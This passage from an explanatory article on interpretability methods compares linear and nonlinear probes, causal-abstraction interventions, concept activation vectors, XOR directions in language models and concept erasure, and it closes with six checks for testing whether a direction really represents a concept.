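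Using only linear probes makes curved concepts impossible to find. The network is not limited to one linear step either, as the later layers of the BlueDot classifier showed. When a nonlinear probe succeeds, that is therefore a reason to look for a simple formula and then test whether the network uses it.

### Why interventions do not settle the matter by themselves

Researchers often use interventions for that test. In causal abstraction, they propose an algorithm that the network might follow and look for where the network stores each intermediate value. They then run the network on two inputs, copy the activations they think hold one of these values from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

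The stored value need not lie along a direction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens when the researcher may first convert the activations into new coordinates with any reversible function, swap some of those coordinates, and convert back. They prove that some function of this kind will then match any algorithm to any network, under five assumptions:

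- The possible inputs are countable.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Some setting of each layer's activations produces any given output.
- The order of the network's layers can accommodate the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

In these experiments, the proposed algorithm could match a network that was unable to do the task. The model had to name the recipient in sentences where one person gives something to another. The algorithm first records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible nonlinear map, swapping the recorded order changed the output as predicted in 100% of cases in language models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

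The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences but failed on sentences with names absent from the training data. Testing on new content is therefore a useful safeguard, but Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. They note that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that linear maps can also learn part of the task.

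### When both probes succeed

If a linear and a nonlinear probe both classify the examples well, with similar scores, then one direction separates the classes well and a curved boundary adds little. It remains unclear whether that direction represents the intended concept.

Success on the training examples is almost no evidence that a linear direction captures a concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted concept activation vectors for 148 kinds of object in ResNet50, using 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. All 148 kinds were perfectly separable on the training images, as Cover's theorem leads us to expect, but average accuracy on new images was 81%.

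They then tested how much of that 81% depended on the concept. For "horse", they collected images that the first probe had wrongly classified as horses. They trained a second probe with these false positives as its "horse" examples, so it never received a picture of a horse. Across all concepts, probes trained this way classified real examples with an average accuracy of 74%. The two vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

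Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that the ordinary vectors rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept, such as its usual background. The experiment clearly shows that a vector's accuracy doesn't establish what the vector represents. It is weaker evidence of how much each vector relies on those features, because the false positives are images that scored high on the first vector. A second vector trained on them would resemble the first even if the first were a good direction for horses.

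Correlated concepts cause the same problem in photographs of faces. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found that the vectors for "beard" and "necktie" overlap because both are common in pictures of men. Steering with the necktie vector can therefore add facial hair. Retraining the vectors with a penalty for overlap made them almost perpendicular and left their AUC largely unchanged. Noticeably different directions can sort the examples about equally well, so the AUC alone does not identify the right one.

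A direction can also fail on new data even if the concept is not correlated with another basic feature in the training set. Suppose a layer has three perpendicular directions, one for whether a statement is true, one for whether it is about geography, and one for the XOR of the two. The activation along each direction is +1 when its feature is present and −1 when it is absent. If none of the training statements is about geography, the XOR is present exactly when the statement is true. The "true" and XOR directions then separate the training examples equally well, and a linear probe gives them equal weight.

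On statements about geography, the XOR is present exactly when the statement is false. Its contribution cancels that of the "true" direction, so every statement scores zero and accuracy falls to 50%. One cannot detect this failure from the training data, because the geography feature never varied there.

The probe loses less accuracy on geography if the basic feature varies more than the XOR. Suppose the activation for "true" is ±2, the XOR activation is still ±1, and both have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best probe for the training data is right 98.7% of the time on similar statements and 91.0% on geography. A probe using only the "true" direction would score 97.7% on both.

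Such XOR directions exist in language models, even for features with no evident connection. In Llama 2 13B, a linear probe can detect whether a statement begins with "Alice:" or contains the word "not", but not both. Yet a truth probe trained on statements that begin with "Alice:" works well on those that begin with "Bob:". Truth probes transfer less well from plain statements to negated ones. In this model, basic features seem to vary more than their XORs, which would explain why many probes still work when the data changes. It is unclear why training produces that difference.

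### When only the linear probe succeeds

When a nonlinear probe scores lower than a linear one on new examples, the usual cause is overfitting, as with Hai and Li's kernel classifiers and Lee and Kondor's full quadratic probe, though poor training can also lower the score. The lower score does not mean that the information is unavailable to the nonlinear probe, because such a probe can usually reproduce the linear probe's boundary.

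*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that adding a hidden layer to the probe slightly raised the score, from 0.961 to 0.969, in a transformer layer where the linear probe already did well. In the same layer of a differently trained transformer, where the linear probe did poorly, adding the hidden layer lowered the score from 0.560 to 0.525.

The linear result still holds in such a case, but the comparison does not show that the boundary is flat. The boundary may have a curved part that the nonlinear probe had too few examples to learn. To check this, we can create an artificial curved concept in the same data. We choose a direction that the linear probe reads well, label the examples in the middle of its range as positive and those at both ends as negative, and train the nonlinear probe on these labels. If the nonlinear probe can't find this band, its failure on the real concept is not evidence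 for or against curvature.

### When both probes fail

If both probes fail, the network may not have computed the concept. But the information may also be in another layer or spread over several words, the sample may be too small, or the class may have a shape that neither probe can fit. A quadratic probe, for example, can fail when the class occupies alternate slices of a pie.

*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) reports this outcome in a test of spatial reasoning. The models read a description of someone who turns left or right several times and sees an object after each turn, then had to name the object visible after the last turn. Linear probes on the activations at the end of each turn's description predicted the direction and angle of that turn with more than 99% accuracy in most layers, but were much less accurate on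 the absolute orientation after the turn. Preliminary tests with nonlinear probes led to the same conclusions.

The models may fail to keep track of orientation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the two models whose probing results the paper plots, answered only 48.7% of the questions correctly. But the individual turns were readable, and the final orientation is their sum, so the layer contained enough information to work it out. That information was spread over several positions in the text, and each probe had access to only one. A larger probe with access to all the positions could probably have added up the turns, but then the probe would have been doing the addition itself.

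Yang and colleagues used interventions and found that a small number of attention heads, which move information between words, strongly affected the answer. Fine-tuning only those heads improved performance on the task.

### Why removing a direction can leave the concept readable

Another test of a concept direction is to remove it and check whether the concept can still be read from the activations. Linear erasure methods change the activations so that no linear predictor does better than a constant predictor. The equal-means theorem shows that this is equivalent to making the class means equal.

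The disc already satisfies this condition, so such a method removes nothing, and a quadratic probe still separates the classes perfectly. Deleting h₁ does not hide the disc either, because two cut-offs on h₂ still pick it out fairly well.

Erasure can also be incomplete for a concept that was already linearly separable. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) labelled words as male-biased or female-biased and used their GloVe vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. Before erasure, every classifier they tried, including a linear one, was more than 99% accurate. After linear erasure, a linear classifier was 54% accurate, close to chance, but a network with one hidden layer was still 97% accurate.

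They then tried to erase the concept in the feature space of a kernel. They optimized the direction to remove against a classifier trained to predict gender from what remained. A second network then mapped the result back to ordinary word vectors. This gave some protection against classifiers with the same kernel. With polynomial kernels, for example, accuracy fell to 59% on average. But a polynomial classifier with different settings still reached 98%, and a network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel they had used for erasure. Some of the leftover information may come from the approximate mapping back to word vectors.

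If a nonlinear classifier can still detect a concept after linear erasure, that does not show that the concept's original class boundary was curved. Gender, for example, had a direction that separated the words almost perfectly, but the vectors also contained other traces of gender. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem.

The same redundancy limits what we can conclude about a network's behaviour from removing a direction. If the output doesn't change, the network may be using information about the concept that remains in the activations. Removing a single direction is "not a necessity test", in the words of the full title of *Refit the Probe*. A change in the output is also ambiguous, because the removed direction may have carried a correlated concept.

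### Six checks, in order

The checks below run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding, and each catches a different error.

1. Measure the AUC on new examples. This catches directions that exist only because the layer has more dimensions than the sample has examples. Keep near-copies of a text on the same side of the split, because otherwise they can inflate the AUC or push it below 0.5. Include examples in which features that were constant during training take other values, so that a probe relying on an XOR reveals itself.

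2. Compare the class means. Compute their difference on half of the examples and project the other half onto it. If the two classes have about the same average projection, the means practically coincide, and a linear probe at chance is no evidence that the information is missing. If the means clearly differ but the probe is at chance even on its training data, something went wrong in training the probe.

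3. Fit a small quadratic probe, for instance on the few directions along which the activations vary most. This catches bands, balls and saddles that would otherwise pass for missing concepts. A saddle is also a reason to try different labels, as with "black" in Othello.

4. Relabel the examples and train the probe again. This catches memorisation and shortcuts, provided that the new labels preserve the shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states did so more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still had an AUC 0.26 to 0.28 higher on average. A high control score is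 harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which probes a language model by prompting it, got 74.5% on random word tags and questioned whether such a score reflects only the probe, since the representation itself may help to encode the tags.

5. Repeat the test on an untrained network with the same architecture. This catches concepts that are readable without any learning. For example, the summed output of many ReLU units with random weights and no biases is nearly proportional to the distance from the centre, so a linear probe would find the disc there too. In Llama 2 13B, shuffling the weights leaves "Alice" readable but not its XOR with "not", which suggests that this XOR direction is a product of training.

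6. Change the activations and observe the output. This catches information that is present but unused. The change has to fit the proposed shape. If "country" fills a band, moving a text steadily along the axis across the band should switch the "country" output on and then off again, whereas a concept with a single direction should switch only once. Choose the axis before the intervention, because a flexible map trained to make the intervention succeed may do so in a network with random weights.
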